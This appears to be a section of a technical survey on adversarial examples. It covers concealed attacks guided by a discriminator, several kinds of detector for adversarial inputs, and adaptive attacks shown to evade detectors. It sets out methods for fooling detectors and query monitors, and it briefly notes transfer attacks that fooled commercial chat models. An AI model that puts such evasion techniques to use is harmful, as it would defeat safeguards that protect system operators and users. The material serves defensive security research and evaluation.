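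Making the perturbation inaudible hides the attack from listeners, but software can measure a quiet sound as easily as a loud one. Lossy compression may remove the perturbation, since it discards sounds that people can't hear. Playing the recording through a loudspeaker changes both the speech and the perturbation, so a perturbation that was inaudible in the file may become audible.

### Using a discriminator to guide the attack

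All these penalties require someone to decide in advance what a suspicious series looks like. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network, the discriminator D, to output the probability that a series has been attacked. They then used D's gradients to craft attacks that D would not recognise.

A discriminator trained only on strong attacks may miss weaker ones, so they made the task harder in stages:

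1. Attack the training series with a large step size, and train D to separate the results from the clean series.
2. If D is more than 90% accurate, reduce the step size by 20% and attack the clean series again.
3. Continue training D on the clean series and the new, weaker attacks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until D's accuracy is no longer above 90%.

This took roughly three to eight rounds, depending on the model and dataset. For I-FGSM, the step size started at 0.03, so eight reductions would bring it to about 0.005.

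The attack then leaves D fixed and follows the sign of the gradient of a combined objective. Sokerin and colleagues mainly used two versions:

$$\text{sum: } \; L - \alpha \log D(x) \qquad\qquad \text{harmonic: } \; \frac{2\, L \cdot (-\log D(x))}{L - \log D(x)}$$

L is the victim's loss. The quantity −log D is about 0.1 when D is 90% sure that the series has been attacked, and about 2.3 when D gives a probability of only 10%. Raising it therefore makes the series look clean to the discriminator. (The harmonic version also has a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

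The sum needs a weight α, and a large gain in one term can make up for a poor result in the other. The harmonic version has no α to tune and automatically gives more weight to the gradient of the smaller term. If L is 2.3 and −log D is 0.1, the next step gives the discriminator's gradient about 500 times as much weight as the victim's. The weights even out as −log D approaches L.

Each step of an iterative attack moves every value in the series up or down by a fixed amount, as FGSM does. Over many steps these moves can partly cancel, so the final perturbation can change more gradually from one time point to the next than FGSM's.

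#### Efficiency, concealment and their average

Sokerin and colleagues tested the method on six UCR datasets and four types of classifier (convolutional, recurrent, transformer and state-space), for a total of 24 combinations. They used two scores based on F1. A detector's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of flagged series that are attacked) and its recall (the share of attacked series that it flags).

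Efficiency is 1 minus the victim's F1 score on the attacked series, and concealment is 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score. Successfulness is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the averages for attacks based on I-FGSM and for the smooth gradient method.

| Attack | Efficiency | Concealment | Successfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain I-FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| Smooth gradient method | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
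| I-FGSM, harmonic version | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| I-FGSM, sum version | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |

The concealment score of 0.878 isn't the share of attacks that escaped detection. The description of the test suggests that it used only attacked series, so precision would always be perfect. An F1 score of 0.122 would then mean that the discriminator flagged about 6.5% of the attacked series, and plain I-FGSM's F1 score of 0.761 would mean that it flagged about 61%. Even if the test did include clean series, the concealment score doesn't show how many of them the discriminator would wrongly flag.

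Sokerin and colleagues calculated successfulness for each of the 24 combinations and then averaged the results, so the last column differs from the harmonic mean of the average scores. For plain I-FGSM, the harmonic mean of 0.861 and 0.239 is 0.374, but the column gives 0.300. For the sum version, the harmonic mean is 0.805, but the column gives 0.786. Suppose an attack has an efficiency of 0.9 in two cases, with a concealment of 0 in one and 0.48 in the other. Its successfulness is 0 and 0.63, which averages 0.31, while the harmonic mean of its average scores is 0.38. The first figure is lower because a case with no concealment scores 0, however high its efficiency. Averaging last lowers plain I-FGSM's score more because its results varied so much, from 0 to 1.

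Averaging the individual results by classifier shows where the method worked best:

| Classifier | Plain I-FGSM | Smooth gradient method | Harmonic version | Sum version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| RNNAttention (recurrent) | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| ResCNN (convolutional) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| S4 (state-space) | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

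On the recurrent network, the discriminator had only a small advantage over the smooth gradient method. Adding the sum objective to PGD raised its average successfulness from 0.28 to 0.67.

#### The same discriminator guides and grades

Sokerin and colleagues write that the discriminator serves as both a detector and a penalty on the attack, and they mention no separate detector for the final test. The concealment score therefore measures how well a white-box attack fools the discriminator. Gradient attacks regularly fool networks whose gradients they can use, so a high score is expected and doesn't show that the attack would evade a detector that wasn't used to create it.

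This also makes the comparison with the smooth gradient method unfair. That method had its own discriminator, trained on its perturbations, but never used the discriminator's gradients. Its concealment of 0.641 was therefore measured against an unseen detector, unlike the sum version's 0.878.

One result suggests that the discriminators didn't generalise well. On the Coffee dataset with the convolutional classifier, plain I-FGSM has the maximum successfulness of 1.0. This is possible only if the discriminator flagged none of the attacked series, even though it was trained to recognise I-FGSM at other strengths. Fooling such a detector is weak evidence that a series looks natural.

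The choice of settings also favours the sum version. For each combination, Sokerin and colleagues report the settings and the step with the highest successfulness. They tried four step sizes for plain I-FGSM, but 24 settings for the sum version, which combined the same step sizes with six values of α. The harmonic version had no α to tune and did just as well, so the extra choices can't explain most of the improvement over the plain attack.

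It is also unclear how large the perturbations were, because Sokerin and colleagues don't report how far values moved. Their version of I-FGSM has no clipping step, and the attacks usually ran for at least 40 steps. At the largest step size, 0.05, a value could therefore move by 2.0, which is 20 times the budget Kim and colleagues used. Sokerin and colleagues judge from plots that the concealed attacks leave fewer visible artefacts, but they report no human study.

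The method did poorly with SimBA, an attack that uses queries instead of gradients. SimBA changes one time step at a time and keeps the change if it lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct label. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that these changes are too random for a discriminator to learn a pattern. If so, the discriminator can give the attack little useful guidance, and evading it is only weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect.

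The tests also don't cover transfer, since every attack used the gradients of the classifier it targeted. Sokerin and colleagues propose that future work combine gradients from several models, as ensemble attacks on images do. To work on an unknown system, a concealed attack would have to transfer both from the surrogate to the victim and from the attacker's discriminator to the defender's detector.

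## How do detectors recognise adversarial inputs?

Sokerin and colleagues trained their discriminator on examples of attacks, but a defender can also build a detector from clean inputs alone. Most detectors compute a single score for each input and flag the input if the score passes a threshold.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Loosening the threshold raises both the detection rate (the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of clean inputs that it flags). Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

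A detector with a high AUC can still be useless to a defender who can tolerate few false alarms. Suppose the detector rates 2% of clean inputs as more suspicious than every adversarial input, and the other 98% as less suspicious than every adversarial input. The AUC is 0.98, but a defender who can flag at most 1% of clean inputs would catch no attacks.

False alarms matter because attacks are usually rare. If 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial and the detector flags 5% of clean inputs, it will raise about 500 false alarms for each real attack, even if it catches every attack. Reducing this to one false alarm per attack would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. A company might accept 500 false alarms if each one only sends an image to a slower model to be checked again, but not if each one locks a customer out.

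When adversarial inputs are rare, most of the inputs a detector flags may be clean. Most tests obscure this problem because about half of their inputs are adversarial. For example, *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a test in which 95% of the inputs its detector flagged were adversarial. The other figures for this test imply that it contained roughly equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, and that the detector flagged about 5% of the clean ones. If only 1 input in 10,000 were adversarial, about 0.2% of the flagged inputs would be adversarial.

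### Discriminators trained on attacks

A discriminator can use the raw input, the victim's output or the victim's internal features. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, use internal features. Their basic detector

1. runs the image through the protected classifier and takes the features from four of its stages;
2. condenses the features from each stage into a list of 128 numbers;
3. measures how similar the four lists are, and mixes information between similar ones;
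4. passes the result to a small network, which outputs the probability that the image is adversarial.

The detector was trained on clean images and on PGD versions of the same images, while the classifier stayed fixed. With this approach, nobody has to specify in advance what an attack looks like. But the detector may learn patterns specific to the attack in its training data, or to the network whose features it takes as input.

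### Distance from normal features

Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of clean inputs. One measure is density, which is high when many clean examples lie nearby:

$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(x_i) \rVert^2}{h^2}\right)$$

Here z(x) is the list of features in the classifier's last hidden layer, the xᵢ are clean training examples from the class that the classifier chose, and h sets how close features must be to count as near. If an attack makes the classifier call a dog a cat, the picture's features may still be some distance from those of real cats, which gives a low density. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) credits Reuben Feinman and colleagues with using density, along with a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, to detect adversarial examples.

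Adversarial examples tend to lie in regions with a higher local intrinsic dimension than clean inputs do. This dimension measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance brings in four times as many neighbours, the dimension is 2, and if it brings in eight times as many, it is 3.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. With μ as the average features of a class and Σ as their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

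$$d^2 = (z(x) - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z(x) - \mu)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and each is 1 above its average. The first is then 0.5 standard deviations from its average and the second is 10, so almost all of the distance comes from the second feature.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports uneven results for a detector based on local dimension. On ImageNet, with a convolutional DenseNet-121 as the victim, the detector's AUC was 0.99 for FGSM and 0.98 for PGD but only 0.59 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110, it was 0.74 for FGSM, 0.68 for PGD and 0.56 for AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. These are the detector's better results, since its training data included the attacks it was tested on.

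### Disagreement after simplifying the input

Feature squeezing, a method by Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi, compares the classifier's class probabilities before and after simplifying the picture, for example by blurring it or reducing the number of brightness levels. The score is the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. If the classifier gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% for the original picture, but 20% and 80% for the simplified one, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2.

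Reducing 256 brightness levels to 8, for example, turns both 100 and 108 into 109, which erases the difference between them. But it turns 124 into 109 and 132 into 146, which increases the difference from 8 to 37. The method can work without restoring the original picture, as long as the reduction changes the classifier's answer more for adversarial pictures than for clean ones.

Transferable attacks may be harder to detect by comparing the classifier's predictions before and after a mild simplification of the image. Attacks such as DIM and OPS search for perturbations that still work after the image has changed, so the classifier may make the same wrong prediction both times. Zhao and colleagues' results with DiffPure also suggest that smooth perturbations survive cleaning better than fine-grained ones.

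### Inconsistency between layers

Yun and colleagues observed that a perturbation often grows suddenly as it passes through the victim network. They compared clean images with altered versions of them on 12 combinations of dataset and network. The difference between the two versions grew unusually fast between at least one pair of layers 87.5% of the time for adversarial perturbations, compared with 3.6% for harmless alterations such as crops or flips. On average, 70% of the total growth happened at a single step.

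A deployed detector can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the clean original. Yun and colleagues instead trained small networks, on clean images only, to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from that of the last hidden layer. If eₖ is the reconstruction error for layer k and there are n such layers, the score is

$$\big(\ln n - H\big) \cdot \ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

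H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. The bracket is zero when all the errors are equal, so an attack that disturbed every layer equally would score zero, however large the errors were. With four layers, the bracket rises to about 1.39 when one layer accounts for nearly all the error.

This check can't cover the final output, since there is no later layer to reconstruct it from. A separate check applies a few learned transformations to the image and compares the change in the output to the change in the internal features. The detector then converts each score to the number of standard deviations it would be from the average if clean scores followed a bell curve, and adds the squares. For example, a score higher than 97.7% of clean scores converts to 2, and a score equal to the median clean score converts to 0, so the total is 2² + 0²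 = 4.

On CIFAR-10, the combined detector's AUC was above 0.998 for FGSM and AutoAttack, and was 0.96 for Square, an attack that uses queries instead of gradients. On ImageNet, its AUC was 0.976 for FGSM, 0.9999 for PGD and 0.912 for Carlini–Wagner. The output check alone had a higher AUC for Carlini–Wagner, 0.941, so combining the scores doesn't always improve detection.

SimBA, which also relies on queries, fooled the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier on 94.5% of the images it had originally classified correctly. With the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, SimBA both fooled the classifier and escaped detection on only 2.4%.

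In all of these tests, the attacker used the protected classifier's own gradients or outputs, so the tests don't show whether an example computed on a surrogate would cause the same sudden growth between layers.

To set the false-positive rate, the defender scores a separate set of clean images and chooses a threshold that the target share of them exceeds. With 5,000 images and a 5% target, the detector flagged 5.6% of new clean images. It flagged too many clean images when they were of a considerably different kind, but the rate returned to between 4.5% and 5.4% after Yun and colleagues reset the threshold using clean images of the new kind.

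### Tests on batches

A statistical test can judge many inputs together, which may reveal a pattern too weak to recognise in any one of them. The defender keeps a reference set of clean inputs and collects a batch of recent queries. The test then

1. calculates a number that measures how much the two sets differ;
2. mixes the sets, redivides them at random many times, and recalculates the number each time;
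3. flags the batch if the original number exceeds at least 95% of the random ones.

If the queries come from the same source as the reference set, the test flags at most 5% of batches, whichever measure of difference the defender uses. But it responds to any change in the inputs, so a new camera could trigger it even without an attack.

Earlier tests mostly compared the average features of the two sets. Zhou and colleagues argue that adversarial examples often change the spread of the features more than their average. USAD therefore measures the spread of a set S as

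$$V(S) = 1 - \text{average similarity between two different inputs in } S$$

and uses the squared difference between the two spreads. The similarity of two inputs is 1 if their features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.4 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, and the squared difference is 0.04.

USAD also adds random noise to each input several times and records how the features vary. Features should vary more for inputs near a decision boundary. It then combines the two measures, accounting for how strongly they correlate on clean data.

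The next table shows how often each test flagged a batch. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack was PGD with a budget of 4/255. SAMMD is an earlier test based on average features.

| Batch | SAMMD (%) | Spread only (%) | Noise only (%) | USAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 adversarial | 29 | 100 | 49 | 100 |
| 50 adversarial | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 adversarial, 30 clean | 20 | 99.8 | 14 | 90 |
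| 10 adversarial, 40 clean | 5 | 78 | 7 | 35 |
| 50 clean | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

USAD detects every batch of ten adversarial images, but only 35% of batches that mix ten adversarial images with 40 clean ones. The spread measure alone does much better on these mixed batches, where the noise measure contributes little. The noise measure is more useful in other cases, such as FGSM images for a vision transformer with a budget of 8/255, where it flagged every batch and the spread measure flagged 64%.

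If only 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, about 1 in every 200 batches of 50 inputs contains an attack, and the other 49 inputs in that batch are almost certainly clean. Over 200 batches, the test would raise about ten false alarms and probably miss the attack. The test suits a defender who expects many adversarial inputs at once. Weak perturbations are also harder to detect. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, USAD flagged between 22% and 81% of fully adversarial batches, depending on the attack.

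Zhou and colleagues tested transferred examples by computing them on two wide ResNets and a Swin transformer, then trying to detect them using the features of the ResNet-18. For five attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of 50 images. SAMMD flagged 99.5% of AutoAttack batches when the examples were computed on the ResNet-18 itself, but between 37% and 40% when they were transferred. These rates don't measure how many of the images fooled the ResNet-18.

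SAMMD's scores are not very stable, however. Zhou and colleagues report a detection rate of 83% in one test and 56% in another for PGD on the ResNet-18, with the same stated budget and batch size. USAD's exact lead over SAMMD is therefore uncertain.

### Watching a user's queries

A query-based attacker may send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. The series may reveal the attack even if no single query looks suspicious. Detectors that look for such series keep a record of past queries.

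An early system compared queries only within each account, so it could miss an attacker who used several accounts. Blacklight pools the queries from all accounts. It turns short stretches of pixels into fingerprints and flags a query that shares many fingerprints with an earlier one. This could also flag harmless queries, such as the long series of nearly identical pictures that a fixed security camera sends.

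Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to tell the two cases apart by looking at the classifier's answers. Their system first groups similar queries, using coarse fingerprints with a secret random element. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it takes the label that the classifier gave to the first one and lists the probability of that label for every query in order. During an attack, this probability tends to drift as the attacker builds on earlier answers. The system checks for such a drift with the Ljung–Box statistic:

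$$Q = n(n+2) \sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

where n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart, and h is the largest gap considered. With 15 queries, a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours and h = 1, Q is 8.9. Unrelated values would produce a Q this large only about 0.3% of the time. The system flags a group when this chance is below 2.5%.

Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. They chose the thresholds using the Square attack, then tested the system on Square and four other query-based attacks. The table gives averages over all five attacks.

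| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries flagged (%) | CIFAR-10: false positives (%) | ImageNet: attack queries flagged (%) | ImageNet: false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97 | 31 | 91 | 42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6 |

Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate in two ways, as the share of benign queries that the system flags and as the share of flagged queries that are benign. Their figures fit only the first definition. Under the second, and the matching definition of the detection rate, each pair of detection and false positive rates would add up to 100%, but the reported rates do not. A false positive rate of 6% would still mean many false alarms on a busy service.

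The assumption that answers to harmless queries don't drift is also doubtful, since the answers would change gradually as someone walked towards a camera. Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills in the main test, which would hide such drift, but in a smaller test with successive stills their system flagged none of the harmless series.

No such system can detect a pure transfer attack, which sends the victim no trial queries. Even an attacker who tried ten finished versions of one picture would stay below the 15 queries this system needs. Lee and colleagues tested only query-based attacks. They consider transfer attacks less realistic because the surrogate needs similar training data and may be expensive to train. However, attackers have since fooled commercial chat models using public CLIP models they didn't have to train.

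A monitor might detect the queries that Papernot, Jha and colleagues used to train their surrogate, but only if those queries were similar enough to one another.

### Detectors for time series

Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data*, treated FGSM and I-FGSM examples as outliers. Their detector describes clean series by a few measures of irregularity and flags any series whose measurements are unusual. Its best accuracy on any dataset from the UCR archive was 97%, but both attacks leave the sawtooth pattern that irregularity measures should detect most easily.

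*Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) replaced these measures with a recurrence plot, a grid in which the cell in row i and column j shows whether the series has similar values at times i and j. A regular heartbeat produces long diagonal lines, and a perturbation adds small local marks. The detector learns what the plots of clean series look like and flags outliers. On all 85 datasets in the 2015 UCR archive, against FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD attacks, it outperformed the previous best method and ran 3.65 times faster on average.

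#### Comparing forecasts from parts of a series

Detectors designed for classifiers can't always be used with forecasters, especially commercial ones whose internal features are private. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a detector for energy forecasting that needs only the forecasts. It works with large pretrained forecasters, some based on language models, that accept inputs of any length.

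The detector can split 480 hourly readings into two series, one with the odd-numbered readings and one with the even-numbered readings. It then gets a forecast from each series and calculates the correlation between the two forecasts. Both halves of a clean series follow the same trend, so their forecasts should be similar. A perturbation computed for the full series may affect the two halves differently. The defender sets the correlation threshold using only clean series.

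Ma and colleagues tested three forecasters on data about electricity transformers, northern Illinois power use, and Romanian power use. The main attack estimated gradients by querying the forecaster. The ranges below cover all three datasets and, for TimeGPT, several ways of dividing the series.

| Forecaster | Clean series flagged (%) | Attacked series missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–5.2 | 0–7.3 |
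| TimeLLM | 1.0–7.2 | 0.9–8.7 |
| TimesFM | 0–3.9 | 0–1.9 |

In a white-box test on TimesFM with the Illinois data, the detector missed no FGSM or I-FGSM examples and 1% of PGD examples.

Ma and colleagues set the thresholds to flag between 0.7% and 1.5% of clean series, so the actual false-alarm rate was sometimes about five times as high as intended. At 7.2%, an hourly forecaster would have nearly two false alarms a day. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since one test had only 66 clean series.

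Ma and colleagues made every attack for the forecaster under test and didn't try transferred examples. These could be harder to detect, because the method relies on perturbations failing when the input changes, and a perturbation that works on several forecasters may also work on both halves of a series. Correlation also misses differences in level. The forecasts 10, 12, 14 and 20, 22, 24 have a correlation of 1, although the second is much higher. Ma and colleagues report that distance-based measures, which would register this difference, work about as well.

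### New attacks

A detector trained on one attack may fail on another. Yun and colleagues compared detectors whose training included the test attack with detectors trained only on other attacks. The table gives the AUC for local dimension and for a neighbour graph, which links an input to similar examples in a reference set.

| Data and attack | Local dimension, attack seen | Local dimension, attack unseen | Neighbour graph, attack seen | Neighbour graph, attack unseen |
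|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.992 | 0.903 | 0.995 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 0.981 | 0.526 | 0.984 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.680 | 0.613 | 0.914 | 0.631 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.859 | 0.662 | 0.988 | 0.947 |

On ImageNet, the local-dimension detector is almost perfect on PGD but can do little better than guessing on other attacks. The layer-based detector avoids this drop because it is trained only on clean images, not on any particular attack.

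*NeuroTrace* (2026) points out that training a detector on a mixture of attacks and then testing it on each of them shows that it can handle several known attacks, but not that it would recognise an unknown one.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* reports better results for unseen attacks. Its detector was trained on a fast gradient attack and PGD, both computed on a ResNet-18, and was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four other attacks. The best existing detector for each attack was 90% to 94.5% accurate, and beat the new one on one of the four. The new detector's accuracy and detection rates imply that it flagged 5% to 11% of clean inputs as adversarial.

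*FeatureLens* (2025) uses features of the image itself instead of the victim model's internal activity, and reports substantial gains on unseen attacks. Its tests include DAmageNet, a public collection of adversarial images designed to transfer, so they cover at least one kind of transferred example.

### New networks

A detector that reads a model's internal features may stop working when a company replaces the model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this by moving their discriminator between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, in both directions, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

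| Detector on the new network | AUC |
|---|---|
| Old detector, reused without further training | 0.299 |
| New detector, trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| Old detector, adapted with GraphRectify | 0.877 |

An AUC of 0.299 is worse than guessing, so the reused detector usually scored adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the two networks' features, but that can't fully explain it, because features that were uninformative to the detector should give an AUC of about 0.5. The attacks in this test were also designed to lower the detector's score, which probably pushed the scores of adversarial images below those of clean ones.

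GraphRectify keeps the part of the detector that compares the four stages and retrains only the part that condenses the new network's features. It also runs the image through the old network and uses the old network's features to make small corrections to the new network's features. Without these corrections, the AUC was 0.819, lower than for a detector trained from scratch, so the improvement depends on keeping the old network running.

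Adaptation had the largest advantage over training from scratch in the move to MobileNetV2 (an AUC of 0.850 compared with 0.781). However, training from scratch did better with only 1% of the training data for the new network (0.789 compared with 0.764). The AUC also makes all of these detectors look better than they are. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the adapted detector classified only 70.8% of images correctly as clean or adversarial.

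*Provable Adversarial Detection* reports a smaller drop in accuracy when the network changes. Its detector, trained on attacks against a ResNet-18, was 87% to 95% accurate on adversarial examples for another network, FourierNet, while the best existing detectors reached 74% to 77%. Its detector also flagged up to 19% of clean inputs as adversarial.

Moving a detector to a new network differs from detecting a transferred attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far computed every adversarial image on the network the detector was protecting. In a transfer attack, the detector and the victim stay the same, but the perturbation comes from a network the defender has never seen.

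## Do detectors work against attackers who know about them?

Most of the detection rates in the previous section were measured on attacks designed without considering the detector. Such an attack is optimized only to raise the classifier's loss, so any detectable trace it leaves is accidental. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can try to avoid leaving that trace.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that a tester designs with full knowledge of the defence, after the defender has completely specified it. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester has to attack the new version. The final adaptive attack serves the same purpose as unseen test data for an ordinary model.

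### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

In general form, an adaptive attack on a detector solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where D is the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs, and λ is its weight. The discriminator penalties for time series have the same form.

The linear example from the first section shows how a detector can force the attacker to use a larger perturbation without preventing the attack. Suppose the classifier and the detector each have 1,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, the signs match on half of the coordinates, and the attacker wants to lower both scores. With ε = 0.1, an attack that ignores the detector lowers the classifier's score by 1.0 and leaves the detector's score unchanged. With λ = 1, the two gradients cancel on the 500 coordinates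 where the signs differ, so the attacker changes only the other 500 and both scores fall by 0.5. To lower both by 1.0, the attacker must double ε to 0.2.

### Evaluations from 2017 to 2021

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than originally reported even when the attacker didn't know about them, mainly because the original tests used weak attacks such as FGSM. One detector, a network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

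Attacks that took the detector into account evaded all ten detectors. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably, but only on simple data. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so a detector's value can be measured by how much it increases the perturbation's overall length.

| Detector | Data | Average length, no detector | Average length, evading the detector |
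|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Density of features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector repeatedly switches off random parts of the classifier and measures how much its answer varies. On images of digits, evading either this detector or the density detector required perturbations large enough that people might begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, the density detector failed even against attackers who weren't trying to evade it. In 80% of cases, it rated the adversarial image as more normal than the original because the adversarial image had a higher density.

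The dropout detector still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then chose a different objective, which fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

Another detector had seemed to work because of a quirk in MNIST. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. The detector relied on the resulting statistical difference, which disappeared on CIFAR-10.

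Combining weak detectors didn't help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) attacked feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying the picture. On CIFAR-10, reducing each colour channel to 8 levels raised the average length of a successful perturbation from 0.214 to 0.945, while smoothing the picture didn't raise it at all. A detector that used both was not much stronger than one that only reduced the colours. The paper also combined three unrelated detectors, and evading all three took only slightly more distortion than evading the strongest one alone.

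By 2020, many researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen defences that had passed such tests and appeared at leading conferences, as they report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defences used various strategies, including detection. No single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A benchmark that runs the same attacks on every model therefore can't replace adaptive attacks, and a defence may withstand an adaptive attack because the tester lacked skill or didn't try hard enough.

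One difficulty is choosing λ. If it is too small, the detector catches the example, and if it is too large, the classifier labels the example correctly. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack that avoids the weighted sum. It works on one goal at a time and removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other. The attack reduced the accuracy of four detection defences to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the examples.

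These results depend on the perturbation budget. Yun and colleagues report how four older detectors performed against this attack on CIFAR-10. None stopped any attacks at a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, but one stopped 62.6% when the budget was about a third as large.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an input. This helps explain why so many detectors failed. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on a clean picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it.

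Given a possibly altered picture z, the new classifier

1. runs the detector on z and returns its label if the detector accepts z;
2. otherwise searches all the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label.

Suppose z is within ε/2 of the clean picture x. The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a picture z′, then

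$$d(x, z') \le d(x, z) + d(z, z') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

where d is the distance between two pictures. Within ε of x, the detector accepts only pictures that it labels correctly, so the label of z′ is correct. The same reasoning covers the first step, where the detector accepts z itself. Error-correcting codes have a similar property, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

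The new classifier is too slow to use, because nobody knows how to search all the pictures near z efficiently when the detector is a neural network. The theorem also has a converse, in which a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector that is robust at ε. This detector rejects any picture with a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently, so it may reject many clean pictures.

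#### Checking claims about detectors

The theorem lets us compare claims about detectors with the better-tested results for classifiers. For example, a detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 could be converted into a slow classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr cited at 4/255, among those trained without extra data, was about 79% robust.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. The table shows four types of detector described earlier. "Robust accuracy" is the share of pictures on which the system is robust, as defined above. For detectors, the figures are lower bounds that Tramèr calculated from their published error rates.

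| Detector | Data | Budget for the detector | Detector's implied robust accuracy (%) | Best classifier at half the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | MNIST | length 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | length 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | length 1.0 | 67 | 54 |

The theorem doesn't prove these figures wrong, since a slow robust classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr doubts that it is, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training produces networks that are fully robust on their training images but not on new ones.

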